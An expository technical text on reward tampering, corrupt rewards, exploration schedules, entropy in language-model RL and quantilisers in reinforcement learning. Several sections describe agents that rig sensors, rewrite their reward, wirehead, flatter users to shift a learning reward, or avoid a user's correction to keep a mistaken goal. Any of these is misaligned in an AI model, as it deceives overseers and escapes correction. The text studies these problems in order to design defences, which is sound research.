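In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) distinguish tampering with the reward function from tampering with its inputs. An agent tampers with the function if it edits the program that computes its reward, or skews the feedback used to train that program. A self-driving car that exploits a GPS bug to appear to have arrived is tampering with the inputs, because it gives the function false information.

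To discourage changes to the function, they recommend current-reward-function optimisation, an idea that they trace to Jürgen Schmidhuber. An ordinary agent making a plan at step k adds up

R_k+1(s_k+1) + R_k+2(s_k+2) + …

where each R is the reward function in force at that step. The redesigned agent uses today's function throughout:

R_k(s_k+1) + R_k(s_k+2) + …

Suppose a cleaning robot gets a reward of 1 for each clean room but could rewrite its reward function to give 100 a step for doing nothing. The ordinary agent values ten idle steps after the rewrite at 1,000, while the redesigned agent values them at 0 because it uses the current reward function, which gives nothing for a dirty house.

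An agent that evaluates future outcomes with its current reward function may also have an incentive to protect that function from correction. In the 2021 paper's example, the designers want an agent to collect diamonds, but its reward function mistakenly rewards collecting rocks. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects the mistake. An agent that predicts how the correction would change its later behaviour avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks.

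Everitt and colleagues therefore suggest an agent that plans as if it will follow today's reward function forever. This agent has no reason to seek or avoid the correction, and in the example it ends up collecting diamonds. But it also has no reason to protect its reward function from accidents.

The proof requires that the reward function depends only on the state of the world, and that the function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other people or systems could read the function, for example, the agent might rewrite it to look cooperative. The method also doesn't improve a bad reward function.

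It also doesn't prevent the agent from tampering with its inputs. If the agent tapes a picture of a diamond over its camera, the current reward function counts the picture as a diamond. A better remedy, which the 2021 paper credits to Bill Hibbard, is to calculate reward from what the agent believes about the world. An agent that remembers taping up a picture doesn't believe there is a diamond behind it. This works only if the reward function can interpret the agent's beliefs correctly and the observations sometimes reveal whether the task is done. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* accepts that Hibbard's approach needs an agent with an accurate model of its environment, but argues that an agent without one would fail in simpler ways; for example, it might shoot itself because it mistook a pistol for a hair dryer.

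### Value reinforcement learning

*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) considers an agent that has a reason to mislead itself, unlike the agent in Theorem 16, which the evidence could mislead. The paper's agent uses reward to learn which outcomes its designers value, then tries to bring those outcomes about.

This alone doesn't prevent tampering. Everitt and Hutter give the example of a chess agent that is two-thirds sure a loss is worth −1 to its designers, but thinks there is a one-third chance it is worth +1. A neutral position is worth 0 either way. The agent can lose on purpose and set its sensor to report +1. That reading fits only the hypothesis that losing is good, so the agent becomes certain of it and values the outcome at 1. They prove that an agent like this always assigns actions the same values as an ordinary reinforcement learning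 agent does.

They therefore restrict what it can do. For each action, the agent makes two predictions of the reward it would observe, one from its model of how states and sensors produce readings and one from its beliefs about what the designers value. It may take the action only if the two predictions agree. If it rigs the sensor and loses, its model predicts a reading of +1 with certainty, but its beliefs about the designers give that reading a probability of only one third. The restriction therefore rules the action out. Losing with an honest sensor is allowed, but is worth

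2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × (+1) = −1/3

so the agent prefers the neutral position. The designers never have to list the actions that count as tampering.

The restriction prevents the agent from expecting an action to shift its beliefs in a particular direction, which is much the same requirement as unriggability. The agent can still learn from the reward it receives, just as someone learns whether there is milk in the fridge by looking rather than by deciding to look.

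Everitt and Hutter assume that the two predictions agree whenever the sensor is working, and designers would have to ensure this. They also assume that at least one action passes the test, and that the sensor stays accurate unless the agent deliberately interferes with it. Their proof covers only one action followed by one reward, and they leave longer sequences as an open problem.

### Feedback about a state from other states

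The shower robot receives information about the shower only while it is standing in the shower, where its sensor is broken. To avoid this problem, Everitt and colleagues propose decoupled feedback. In each state, the agent receives a report on the reward of some other state, chosen at random. For example, the robot might ask a person in the kitchen whether it should spend time showering.

In an example with two states, each true reward is 0 or 1 and at most one state is corrupt. An ordinary agent observes a reward of 0 in state 1 and 1 in state 2. An agent with decoupled feedback receives a report on both states from each state, and both reports give 0 for state 1 and 1 for state 2. The table shows which states would have to be corrupt for each possible pair of true rewards.

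| True rewards of states 1 and 2 | Corrupt states needed, ordinary feedback | Corrupt states needed, decoupled feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | None | None |
| 0 and 0 | State 2 | Both |
| 1 and 1 | State 1 | Both |
| 1 and 0 | Both | Both |

Since at most one state can be corrupt, the ordinary agent can rule out only the last row, while the agent with decoupled feedback can rule out all but the first. Here the ordinary agent would lose nothing by choosing state 2, because state 1 isn't better in any of the rows it can't rule out. With more than two levels of reward, its uncertainty could lead it to choose the worse state. For example, if it observed 0.5 in state 1 and 1 in state 2, the true reward in state 2 might be 0.

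Everitt and colleagues prove that the agent can learn all the true rewards if each state's reward can be observed from at least one state known to be safe, or from more than 2q states, where q is the maximum number of corrupt states. If up to two states can be corrupt, five reports are enough, because at least three must be correct, so the majority is right. The agent's average regret per step then falls towards zero. Ordinary reinforcement learning meets these conditions only if corruption is impossible, because the agent can observe a state's reward only from that state.

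Learning from human actions is better but not always sufficient. In another example from the 2017 paper, an agent in a certain state always sees a person act as if they want to be there. The person may like the state, or the agent's view of them may be corrupt there. No other state offers evidence about which is true, so an agent that considers corruption less likely stays there forever. Everitt and colleagues think stories about many different situations, or careful human evaluations made back in the lab, are more likely to meet the conditions.

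The guarantee holds only if errors come from where the agent is, as when a sensor fails in the shower. If people systematically overrate a certain state, all five reports on it could be wrong in the same way. This limits how much decoupled feedback can help with a reward model that overrates long answers, because the model will make the same mistake wherever the agent is.

### Whether a trained agent wants reward

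Most of the agents discussed so far maximise expected reward by definition. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner, one of the researchers behind shard theory, argues that training with reward doesn't necessarily produce such agents. In his view, reward strengthens the computations that led to it, and the agent needn't represent reward at all, let alone pursue it.

Suppose a trainer presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that were active at the time, such as those for recognising rubbish and carrying it to the bin. The robot may later learn that the button exists, and even that pressing it would change its network. But if the robot has never pressed the button, no reward has strengthened the tendency to press it. A robot that cares about clean floors might even avoid the button, because a press could change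 what the robot cares about.

A Q-learning agent that kept trying every action in every state would eventually learn to tamper if tampering yielded the most reward, but no agent comes close to exploring that thoroughly in practice. Suppose tampering takes twenty specific actions in a row, each chosen from five options, and none of them ever has the highest estimated value. An epsilon-greedy agent with ε = 0.1 takes each of these actions with probability 0.02, so its chance of completing the sequence in one attempt is 0.02²⁰, or about 1 in 10³⁴.

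One reply to Turner's argument is that some tampering is much easier to find: the robot could enter the shower by chance, for example. The argument is most convincing for tampering that requires a long and unusual plan.

Another reply is that some agents are built to plan. They learn a model of the environment that also predicts rewards, and search for the actions with the highest predicted total reward. If the model is good enough, such an agent could discover all twenty steps without taking any of them. This agent pursues reward because its programmers wrote the search to do so.

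It is also unclear which computations the reward strengthens. "Put rubbish in the bin" and "do whatever makes the trainer press the button" produce the same behaviour as long as the trainer makes no mistakes. But if the trainer sometimes presses the button when the robot has only swept the rubbish under a rug, a robot that aims at button presses will get more reward, so training will favour it. That robot could come to pursue something very close to reward without having touched the button.

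In 2025, Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, considered reward functions that keep learning. This case is harder for Turner's argument because the agent must remain inexperienced with tampering for as long as it keeps learning, not just until initial training ends. The agent may also be more likely to discover tampering by accident. For example, if user feedback updates the reward function, the agent could influence it by flattering users, which it might do by chance in ordinary conversation. A reward function that keeps learning could also start to penalise flattery, but only if people notice it.

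Turner is right that an agent trained with reward doesn't automatically want reward, but his argument doesn't rule out that it will. Whether it does probably depends on how it explores, whether it plans and how often its reward is wrong.

### What the theorems can and can't say about trained networks

Theorem 11 applies to neural networks. Its proof allows a policy to be any rule for turning past observations into actions, so the theorem still holds for a bigger network or one trained for longer. But it concerns the worst case, so designers can't use it to estimate how likely their own system is to face conditions that bad.

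Results about incentives are harder to apply. The delusion box argument shows what would earn the most reward for an agent that can find the best plan and follow it. A trained network might never find that plan, or might pursue something other than reward. The causal diagrams that Everitt and colleagues used in 2021 can show that an agent has no incentive to tamper, but not that it has one, because an arrow means only that one thing might affect another. Everitt and colleagues also leave aside whether a network trained on a safe objective would adopt it.

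*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, a paper about another theoretical agent, defends this kind of work. It argues that "future AI" is too vague to analyse unless researchers replace it with a well-defined algorithm, even one that no computer could run in practice. The hope is that practical versions of the algorithm will keep its safety features.

Proofs about these agents might not hold for real systems, because a proof can depend on a condition that real systems meet only roughly. For instance, value reinforcement learning allows an action only if two predictions of reward match exactly. Predictions from two trained networks would almost never match exactly, so designers would have to accept some difference. Everitt and Hutter list the effect of such approximations among their open questions.

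## How exploration should change as value estimates improve

An agent should explore widely while its value estimates are poor and less as they improve, but it should never stop trying any action. *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* (Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues, 2000) expresses this standard approach as two conditions. The agent must try every action infinitely often in every state that it keeps visiting, and its policy must become greedy in the limit.

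An epsilon-greedy agent meets both conditions if it sets ε = c/n, where n is the number of times it has visited the state and c is between 0 and 1. As n grows, ε shrinks towards 0, so the agent becomes greedy. But the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so the agent never stops making random choices. If ε were c/n² instead, the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … would converge to about 1.64, and the agent might never return to an action whose early rewards were low.

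Singh and colleagues show that a Q-learning agent that meets both conditions ends up with the right value estimates and the best policy. With a constant ε, the agent also learns the right estimates but keeps acting at random on some steps. As ε falls, however, the agent adapts more and more slowly to changes in its environment. The proof also assumes that the agent keeps its estimates in a table and can get from any state to any other.

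### What constant exploration costs

Suppose an agent chooses a million times between two levers with mean rewards of 0.6 and 0.5. (A task like this, with one state and several actions, is called a bandit problem.) If ε stays at 0.1, the agent picks at random about 100,000 times, and about half of those picks choose the worse lever. Each choice of the worse lever loses 0.1 reward on average, for a total loss of about 5,000. The agent keeps losing reward at this rate however accurate its value estimates become.

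Now let ε = min(1, 1000/t), where t is the step number. The agent picks at random for the first 1,000 steps, then makes about 1,000 × ln(1,000) ≈ 6,900 more random picks over the rest of the million steps. Half of these 7,900 picks land on the worse lever, so the agent loses about 395 in reward. Neither total includes losses from greedy steps on which the agent picks the worse lever because its estimates are still wrong.

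Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, analysed schedules of this form:

ε = min(1, cK / (d²t))

K is the number of actions, d is a lower bound on the gap between the best mean reward and the next best, and c is a constant that the designers choose. With K = 2, d = 0.1 and c = 5, the formula gives 1000/t. If c is large enough, the chance of picking a worse action provably falls roughly in proportion to 1/t. The agent's regret, which is the observed reward it loses compared with always picking the best action, therefore grows only with the logarithm of time. Lai and Robbins showed in 1985 that regret must grow at least that fast. Everitt and colleagues measured regret in true reward instead.

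The size of the constant matters in practice. An agent with ε = 0.9/t meets Singh and colleagues' conditions, but it would make only about 13 random picks in a million steps, far too few to reliably tell a mean of 0.6 from a mean of 0.5.

Designers rarely know the gap in advance, so they have to guess the schedule. Auer and colleagues tested theirs on seven sets of levers, averaging the results over 100 runs of 100,000 steps each. With the best c for each set, it nearly always beat the other rules, but no single c worked well on all seven, and performance fell quickly when c was wrong. It also did less well on some sets of ten levers, because epsilon-greedy spreads its random picks evenly over good and bad levers.

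### Why the temperature must follow the reward scale

Softmax exploration is harder to schedule because its choices depend on the gap between values relative to the temperature. Even if the agent knew both levers' means exactly, at T = 1 it would pull the worse one 47.5 per cent of the time, because the gap of 0.1 is small relative to the temperature. Over a million steps, it would lose 47,500 units of reward, almost as much as if it always picked at random. At T = 0.01 it would lose less than 5. As the earlier softmax example showed, a temperature that suits one reward scale is wrong after the designers multiply the rewards by ten.

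Singh and colleagues' softmax schedule adjusts to the scale automatically. It sets

T = C / ln n

where C is the largest difference between the highest estimate in the state and any other estimate there. If the lever estimates are correct, C is 0.1, and after 100 visits T is about 0.022. The agent then picks the worse lever about 1 per cent of the time. If every reward is ten times larger, C and T are ten times larger too, and the agent still picks the worse lever 1 per cent of the time. The schedule meets both of the conditions for convergence, but like ε = 0.9/t it may explore too little to be useful in a reasonable time. Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and colleagues (2017), in *Boltzmann Exploration Done Right*, point out that its regret can grow almost in proportion to time.

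"Boltzmann Exploration Done Right" shows why a single temperature is hard to set. Even with perfect estimates, the temperature must fall about as fast as gap / ln(t × gap²), or regret will grow faster than the logarithm of time. But an agent that lowers the temperature too fast may stop trying the better option. Suppose one lever always gives 0.5, and a better one gives 1 slightly more than half the time and 0 otherwise. If the better lever gives 0 on its first pull, its estimate is 0. If the temperature is also below 1 / (2 ln t) from the start, there is a real chance that the agent never pulls that lever again, so expected regret grows in proportion to time.

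With a gap of 0.1, perfect estimates call for a temperature of about 0.011 after a million steps, while 1 / (2 ln t) is about 0.036. The agent can satisfy both requirements if it stays warm at first and then cools sharply, and Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues give a schedule that does this with logarithmic regret. For the two levers, it keeps T = 1 for about 120,000 steps. This costs about 5,700, more than constant epsilon-greedy loses in the whole million steps. Over ten million steps it does much better, losing about 6,700 against 50,000. The designers have to know the gap and the total number of steps beforehand, however. (The paper's abstract says that any schedule that moves in only one direction is suboptimal. This is broader than the theorems, because this schedule also only ever cools.)

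A single temperature adds as much randomness to an estimate based on two pulls as to one based on two thousand. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues fix this by setting the randomness separately for each action. Ordinary softmax is equivalent to adding random noise, scaled by the temperature, to every estimate and picking the action with the highest total. In their version, the noise for each action is scaled by C/√N instead, where N is the number of times the agent has tried that action and C is now a constant. The scale is C/2 after 4 pulls and C/100 after 10,000. The agent therefore keeps trying a lever that had an unlucky start until it has a better estimate of the lever's value.

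This version works without knowing the gap or the number of steps, and its regret grows at most with the square of the logarithm of time, which is slightly worse than the best possible rate. C should still match the spread of the rewards, so designers who multiply the rewards by ten should also multiply C by ten. A variant for heavy-tailed rewards damps extreme values when it computes the averages, so that one enormous reward doesn't dominate an estimate. *Almost Boltzmann Exploration* (2019) proposes a simpler fix, which adds a small amount of purely random exploration to ordinary softmax.

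### Exploration that follows measured uncertainty

Instead of following a fixed schedule, an agent can explore more where it has evidence that its estimates are poor. Michel Tokic's value-difference-based exploration (2010) does this for epsilon-greedy by giving each state its own ε and adjusting it after every update:

f = (1 − exp(−|ΔQ|/σ)) / (1 + exp(−|ΔQ|/σ))

ε ← δf + (1 − δ)ε

ΔQ is how much the update changed the estimate, σ sets how large a change has to be to raise ε, and δ sets how quickly ε reacts. A common choice for δ is 1 divided by the number of actions. With two actions and σ = 1, a change of 2 in an estimate raises ε from 0.1 to 0.43. If the next change is only 0.01, ε falls back to 0.22.

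Like the temperature, σ has to be set according to the reward scale. The rule can also lower ε too early, because an estimate may stop changing when the agent keeps repeating one familiar action, even though it knows little about the others. Noisy rewards can instead keep ε high when the agent has nothing left to learn, because they keep changing the estimates. *Action Selection Methods in a Robotic Reinforcement Learning Scenario* compared epsilon-greedy, softmax and two versions of Tokic's rule on a household robot task. The version that includes softmax collected the most reward and did so fastest, but the comparison covers only one task.

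Confidence bounds avoid random picks altogether. Auer and colleagues' UCB1 rule tries each action once and then always takes the action with the highest value of

average reward + √(2 ln t / N)

The second term is large for actions that the agent has rarely tried. Suppose that after 1,000 steps it has pulled one lever 900 times with an average reward of 0.6 and the other 100 times with an average reward of 0.5. Their totals are about 0.72 and 0.87, so the agent tries the second lever again. Auer and colleagues' theorem limits the total regret for these two levers after a million steps to about 1,106, including losses from mistaken estimates. The agent doesn't need to know the gap between the levers' average rewards, but the guarantee applies when rewards lie between 0 and 1.

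With Thompson sampling, the agent keeps a probability for each hypothesis about its environment, picks one at random according to those probabilities, and acts as if it were true. If it is 70 per cent sure that the first lever is better, it pulls that lever 70 per cent of the time. In longer tasks it may stick with one hypothesis for many steps, which can waste time if the hypothesis is wrong. *AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016) tested Thompson sampling in a small grid with one source of reward. It did better than Q-learning with epsilon-greedy exploration, but it did not find the reward within the first 50 steps in any of 50 runs.

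An agent with a large neural network may never see exactly the same state twice, so it can't rely on counting visits. Bootstrapped DQN instead trains several value estimates on different samples of experience and uses their disagreement as a sign of uncertainty. *Value of Information-Enhanced Exploration in Bootstrapped DQN* (Plataniotis, Akasiadis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) builds on this by estimating how much new information would be worth. It argues that epsilon-greedy and softmax often perform poorly in complex environments where rewards are rare. But *VDSC* (Captari, Sasso and Sabatelli, 2024) notes that simple methods such as epsilon-greedy still do better than more sophisticated ones across a wider range of tasks.

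Soft actor-critic, which Tuomas Haarnoja and colleagues introduced in 2018, handles the reward scale differently. Its agent maximises reward plus a bonus for entropy, a measure of how random its choices are. A later version adjusts the weight of the bonus automatically, raising it when entropy is below a target and lowering it when entropy is above. If the designers multiply the rewards by ten, the weight rises until the policy is about as random as before. But the designers still have to choose the target, and if it is fixed, the agent stays equally random on average however good its value estimates become.

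### How language models keep exploring

A language model trained by reinforcement learning explores by sampling each token (a word or part of a word) of its answer from its own probabilities, and researchers don't usually set an ε. As training makes the model more confident, it explores less, so training acts as an unplanned cooling schedule.

*Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) gives the usual measure of this randomness. At each position, the entropy is

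H = −Σ p ln p

where the sum runs over all the possible next tokens and p is the probability of each. The entropy of an answer is the average over its tokens. If two tokens are equally likely, H is about 0.69. If one has a probability of 99 per cent and the other 1 per cent, it is about 0.06.

Much of the recent research uses mathematics and programming tasks in which a program can check the answer. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trained eleven models from four families with three algorithms and no KL penalty. In the first 200 steps, about a twelfth of the training, entropy fell by 73 per cent and the models made 76 per cent of their eventual gain in performance. They found that performance R followed the formula

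R = −a·exp(H) + b

where a and b are constants fitted to the data. With invented values of a = 50 and b = 100, a model that starts with an entropy of 0.4 scores about 25. When its entropy has fallen by 73 per cent, it scores about 44. It can never score more than 50, because entropy can't fall below 0. If the formula holds, a model that has used up its entropy can't improve any further.

But the formula doesn't prove that low entropy stops the improvement, because a model naturally becomes more certain as it learns. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that the relation between entropy and performance varied greatly between tasks, and that entropy was a poor guide to performance on most benchmarks. It also found that models that lost more entropy were worse calibrated, meaning that their confidence matched their accuracy less well. *Maximizing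 Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* uses low entropy as the reward, without correct answers to learn from. Losing entropy therefore doesn't always make a model worse at reasoning, though it leaves fewer alternatives for later training to find.

*Revisiting Entropy* attributes most of the loss of entropy to tokens that lead to better results than expected. *UloRL* (2025) attributes it to a narrower group, the tokens in correct answers that the model already gives a very high probability. In a choice between two tokens, raising the probability of one from 99 to 99.5 per cent lowers the entropy from 0.056 to 0.031, while raising a rare token's probability from 10 to 30 per cent increases it from 0.33 to 0.61. When *UloRL* excluded the high-probability tokens in correct answers from training, entropy rose in all three models tested, whereas ordinary training had lowered it.

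Another approach is to reward randomness directly. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) found that entropy is higher at words that connect reasoning steps, such as "because" and "however", and when the model checks its own work. It therefore adds a limited entropy bonus to the signal that determines how strongly each token is reinforced. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025) combines control over individual tokens with a curriculum, because it attributes part of the collapse to training problems being poorly ordered by difficulty.

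Designers can also change the size of the updates. Common training algorithms limit, or clip, how far one update can move a token's probability. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that the lower limit tends to raise entropy and the upper limit tends to reduce it, so designers can adjust both to keep the model exploring. Cui and colleagues instead restrain updates to the tokens that affect entropy most. Their two methods beat the standard algorithm GRPO by an average of 2.0 per cent on a 7-billion-parameter model and 6.4 per cent on a 32-billion-parameter model, according to *Recipe*, a documentation page for the training library verl. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) argues that this approach may restrain tokens that are useful for exploration too much.

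A more fundamental change is to train the model to match its probabilities to the distribution of rewards, so that it keeps producing several good answers. Expected reward is highest when the model gives only the best answer, so maximising it can eliminate others that are nearly as good. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a method called FlowRL that matches the distribution instead, and also covers methods that give bonuses for rare answers.

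A KL penalty can also preserve entropy, because it keeps the model close to its more varied starting point. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions* mentions an argument that the penalty also reduces overfitting to misleading rewards, but omits the penalty because other work found that it often had little effect on reasoning or even harmed it. Omitting it may be sensible when a program can check the answers, but is riskier with a learned reward model, whose rewards are more likely to be misleading.

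### Uncertain estimates and a doubtful reward

All the methods so far reduce the agent's uncertainty about observed reward, but they can't tell it whether that is also the true reward.

Suppose one lever has an observed and a true reward of 0.6, while another has an observed reward of 0.7 but a true reward of only 0.1. The gap in observed reward is 0.1, as before, so the same schedules apply. If the agent's estimates of observed reward are perfect, its expected losses over a million steps are as follows:

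| Exploration | Observed reward lost | True reward lost |
|---|---|---|
| Always random | 50,000 | 250,000 |
| Constant ε = 0.1 | 5,000 | 475,000 |
| ε = min(1, 1000/t) | 395 | 498,000 |

The exploration schedule that loses the least observed reward makes the agent greedier, and because the greedy choice is wrong here, it also loses the most true reward. Confidence bounds don't help, because the bound for the second lever converges to 0.7. Tokic's rule reduces ε as the value estimates settle, so ε falls even faster when a faulty sensor reports the same number every time. An entropy bonus may keep a language model producing several kinds of answer, but they may all be long if the reward model overrates long answers.

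Constant exploration saves about 23,000 of true reward in this example, but only because it sometimes picks the better lever by accident. This is a poor safeguard, and it would waste reward if both rewards were correct. Designers can instead have the policy choose randomly among options that all look good, as quantilisers do.

The agent could also be uncertain about the reward itself, but more visits to the same states would not necessarily resolve that uncertainty, as the careful agent of Theorem 16 showed. The agent needs a different kind of evidence, such as a person's judgement of the result or a report on one state made from another state. Designers can therefore use the number of trials to decide how much an agent explores to improve its estimates, but they should use only evidence about the reward to decide how far to let it optimise.

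### When exploration itself does harm

Exploration can also lead the agent to a faulty reward it would otherwise miss. Suppose a robot can tamper with its reward by taking one particular action out of five. If ε stays at 0.1, the chance that it takes this action at random is 2 per cent on each visit to the state, and the chance that it does so at least once in 200 visits is about 98 per cent. With ε = 0.9/n, it would need more than two billion visits to reach the same chance. A falling ε can therefore greatly delay the discovery, but it doesn't prevent it.

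A planning agent can discover tampering by predicting its effects, without first trying it by accident. In one of Aslanides's demonstrations, an agent searches a grid for a reward dispenser, planning six steps ahead. One tile on the grid lets the agent modify itself so that everything it observes carries the maximum reward. Once the tile comes within six steps, the agent stops looking for the dispenser and heads for the tile. Reducing its random exploration would not have prevented this, because the agent could already predict what the tile would do.

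Other mistakes are permanent. Singh and colleagues assume that an agent can always get back to any state, which is false for a robot that has fallen down the stairs. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) drop this assumption in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. They study asymptotically optimal agents, which in any computable environment eventually do as well as possible from wherever they have ended up. They prove that such an agent will, with probability 1, either destroy itself or become incapacitated, meaning that it loses any further opportunity to destroy itself.

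The agent is in danger because it must keep trying everything, however badly earlier attempts went. It can never rule out that one more attempt will bring the maximum reward forever. If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of destroying the agent, the agent has less than a 0.7 per cent chance of surviving 500 attempts. The proof assumes that the real environment doesn't offer near-maximum reward forever, although the result holds for existing agents of this kind without that assumption.

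The theorem shows that "try everything forever" is a bad goal wherever some mistakes are permanent. It doesn't predict how soon a particular robot will break, because it is about infinite time and agents that consider every computable environment possible. AIXI, the idealised planner in the delusion box, may stop exploring when it expects exploring to do more harm than good. Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable, although it means that AIXI may never find the best action.

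A milder precaution is to have the agent learn the value of the policy it actually follows, including its random steps. Q-learning estimates the value of acting greedily from the next state onwards, so it ignores the danger that a later random action will cause harm. Sarsa, which Singh and colleagues study, uses the action the agent takes next. In their small example, the best route is worth 75.8 and an alternative 74.9. If half of all actions are exploratory, the best route falls to 58.6 because exploring along it risks a harmful action, and the alternative, at 58.8, becomes better. Sarsa therefore tends to keep the agent away from places where exploring is dangerous, but it can only learn about a danger from experience, and it becomes less cautious as exploration declines.

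Cohen and colleagues propose that a mentor should do the exploring. Their agent, Mentee, normally takes the action with the highest expected reward. It sometimes hands control to the mentor, more often when it expects to learn more from watching. They prove that Mentee eventually performs at least as well as the mentor, while its chance of handing over control falls to 0. In a simple test environment with permanent dangers and a weak mentor, Mentee did better than both the mentor and the asymptotically optimal agents.

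The guarantee is weaker than asymptotic optimality, because Mentee may never discover a strategy much better than the mentor's. It also requires a mentor who can be trusted to avoid disasters and who has a lot of time to help early on. Mentee still maximises observed reward, and it asks for help less as it learns more about its environment and mentor, whether or not its reward is correct.

In other methods, the agent explores for itself while a person vetoes dangerous actions. Cohen and colleagues think this is better if the person can recognise every danger. But they worry that in a complex environment, a mentor might avoid a disastrous sequence of actions only because it is unfamiliar, and then fail to recognise the danger when the agent tries it. Mentor-led exploration doesn't depend on the mentor recognising the danger.

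An agent can also ask for help only in certain situations, for instance when its highest and lowest value estimates are close together or when the current state is unlike any it has encountered. This saves the mentor's time, but neither condition would make the shower robot ask for help after enough time in the shower, because its value estimate for staying there would be far above the others and the state would be familiar. Designers could add random checks by a person, but these would take more of that person's time.

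Restricting exploration to actions that the agent can probably undo protects it from permanent mistakes, but it also rules out useful irreversible actions, such as cracking an egg to bake a cake. Practising in a simulator lets the agent make mistakes without doing real damage, but it can only learn to avoid the dangers of the real environment if the simulator includes them. If the simulator uses the same faulty reward as the real environment, the agent will learn to exploit the fault before it reaches the real world.

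## Random choice as a limit on how hard an agent optimises

An agent that always takes the option with the highest score is likely to take one whose score is too high. Suppose a hundred plans are all worth 5, but a reward model's score for each is off by a random amount. The plan with the top score is the one with the largest error in its favour. Exploring for longer doesn't help, because the error is in the reward. But if the agent chooses at random among many plans that score well, it is unlikely to pick the one with the largest error. Unlike exploration, this randomness has to continue after the agent has finished learning.

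### Taylor's quantiliser

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), built the quantiliser on this idea. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, it needs a base distribution, which gives the probability that some trusted source, such as a person doing the same job, would take each action. The quantiliser ranks actions by score, keeps the highest-scoring ones that together make up a fraction f of the base distribution, and picks among them in proportion to their base probabilities. With f = 1, it imitates the person. As f shrinks towards 0, it approaches an agent that always takes the highest-scoring action the person could take.

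Keeping only the top fraction f multiplies the probability of each remaining action by 1/f, so for every action

probability under the quantiliser ≤ base probability / f

Taylor's cost bound follows: if each action has a hidden cost, zero or greater, that the score leaves out, the quantiliser's expected cost is at most 1/f times the person's. Suppose one in a million of the person's actions causes $1 million of hidden damage, an average of $1 per action. A 10 per cent quantiliser takes that action at most ten times in a million, so its damage averages at most $10 per action. If that action has the highest score, an ordinary maximiser takes it every time and causes $1 million of damage each time.

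A smaller f raises the average score but weakens the bound. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, restates Taylor's guarantee as

average true reward ≥ average score − k/f

where k is the most that the person's actions lose on average through hidden costs. For example, suppose the scores of the person's actions are spread evenly from 0 to 10, and k is 0.05.

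| Fraction kept (f) | Average score | Largest hidden loss | Guaranteed true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (imitation) | 5 | 0.05 | 4.95 |
| 10% | 9.5 | 0.5 | 9 |
| 1% | 9.95 | 5 | 4.95 |
| 0.1% | 9.995 | 50 | −40 |

The 10 per cent quantiliser has the best guarantee here. Taylor proved that no other strategy guarantees more than the best quantiliser if designers know only the average hidden cost of the person's actions.

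The guarantee depends on the score erring in one direction. Suppose half of the person's actions are worth 100 less than their scores and the other half 100 more, so that the scores are right on average. If the overrated half has the higher scores, a 50 per cent quantiliser picks only from that half, and every action it takes is worth 100 less than its score. Carey proves that if hidden gains and losses can both be arbitrarily large, only imitation offers any guarantee. If hidden losses have a limit but hidden gains don't, the best guarantee comes from either imitation or full optimisation, and never from a quantiliser in between.

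Carey tested quantilisers by training networks to imitate the best-scoring recordings of human play in three simulated tasks. The scores were deliberately flawed. A car that had to reach a finish line scored for being far to the right, a hopping robot scored for leaning forward, and a pinball player could score by trapping the ball between two bumpers. Agents trained directly on the scores exploited all three and got less true reward than the quantilisers. A 1 per cent quantiliser also clearly beat plain imitation on the hopping robot, but quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks, including pinball, the only task where the theory gave them a guarantee. One reason may be that quantilisers have fewer examples to learn from. The top quarter of the 380 pinball recordings is only 95 games.

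### Random choice among states with corrupt rewards

Everitt and colleagues adapt the quantiliser to their corrupt reward process, in which up to q of the S states may report a false reward. Their agent needs no person to imitate. It visits every state, picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ, goes there and stays. Theorem 23 gives the threshold

δ = 1 − √(q/S)

and proves that the agent's average regret per step is then at most 1 − δ².

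Suppose one state in 1,000 is corrupt, so the threshold δ is about 0.968. The theorem's assumptions ensure that about 32 states have a reward at least that high. In the worst case, one of them is the corrupt state, whose true reward is 0. The agent avoids it with a probability of about 0.968, and then earns at least 0.968 per step. Its average true reward is therefore at least 0.968², or about 0.94, so its regret is at most about 0.06. A higher threshold would raise the minimum reward of the honest states the agent chooses from, but there would be fewer of them, so the agent would be more likely to pick the corrupt one. The formula for δ gives the best balance between these two effects.

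| Share of states that are corrupt | Threshold δ | Largest average regret |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.968 | 0.06 |
| 1% | 0.9 | 0.19 |
| 4% | 0.8 | 0.36 |
| 25% | 0.5 | 0.75 |

Under the same assumptions, both the ordinary agent and the careful agent of Theorem 16 could lose nearly everything. Random choice does better because the corrupt states in these examples are the ones a maximiser prefers. Everitt and colleagues note that randomising would not help if corrupt states were scattered at random among the good ones. The 0.06 is an average over the agent's random picks, and in about one run in thirty the agent could settle permanently in the corrupt state.

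The most important assumption is that high rewards are plentiful. At least half of the states that might be corrupt must have a true reward of 0.5 or more, at least a tenth must have 0.9 or more, and so on. If a house had only three good states and one faulty shower, a robot choosing at random among them would choose the shower a quarter of the time. The theorem also assumes that the agent can reach any state and stay there, which Everitt and colleagues say is rarely true outside toy problems.

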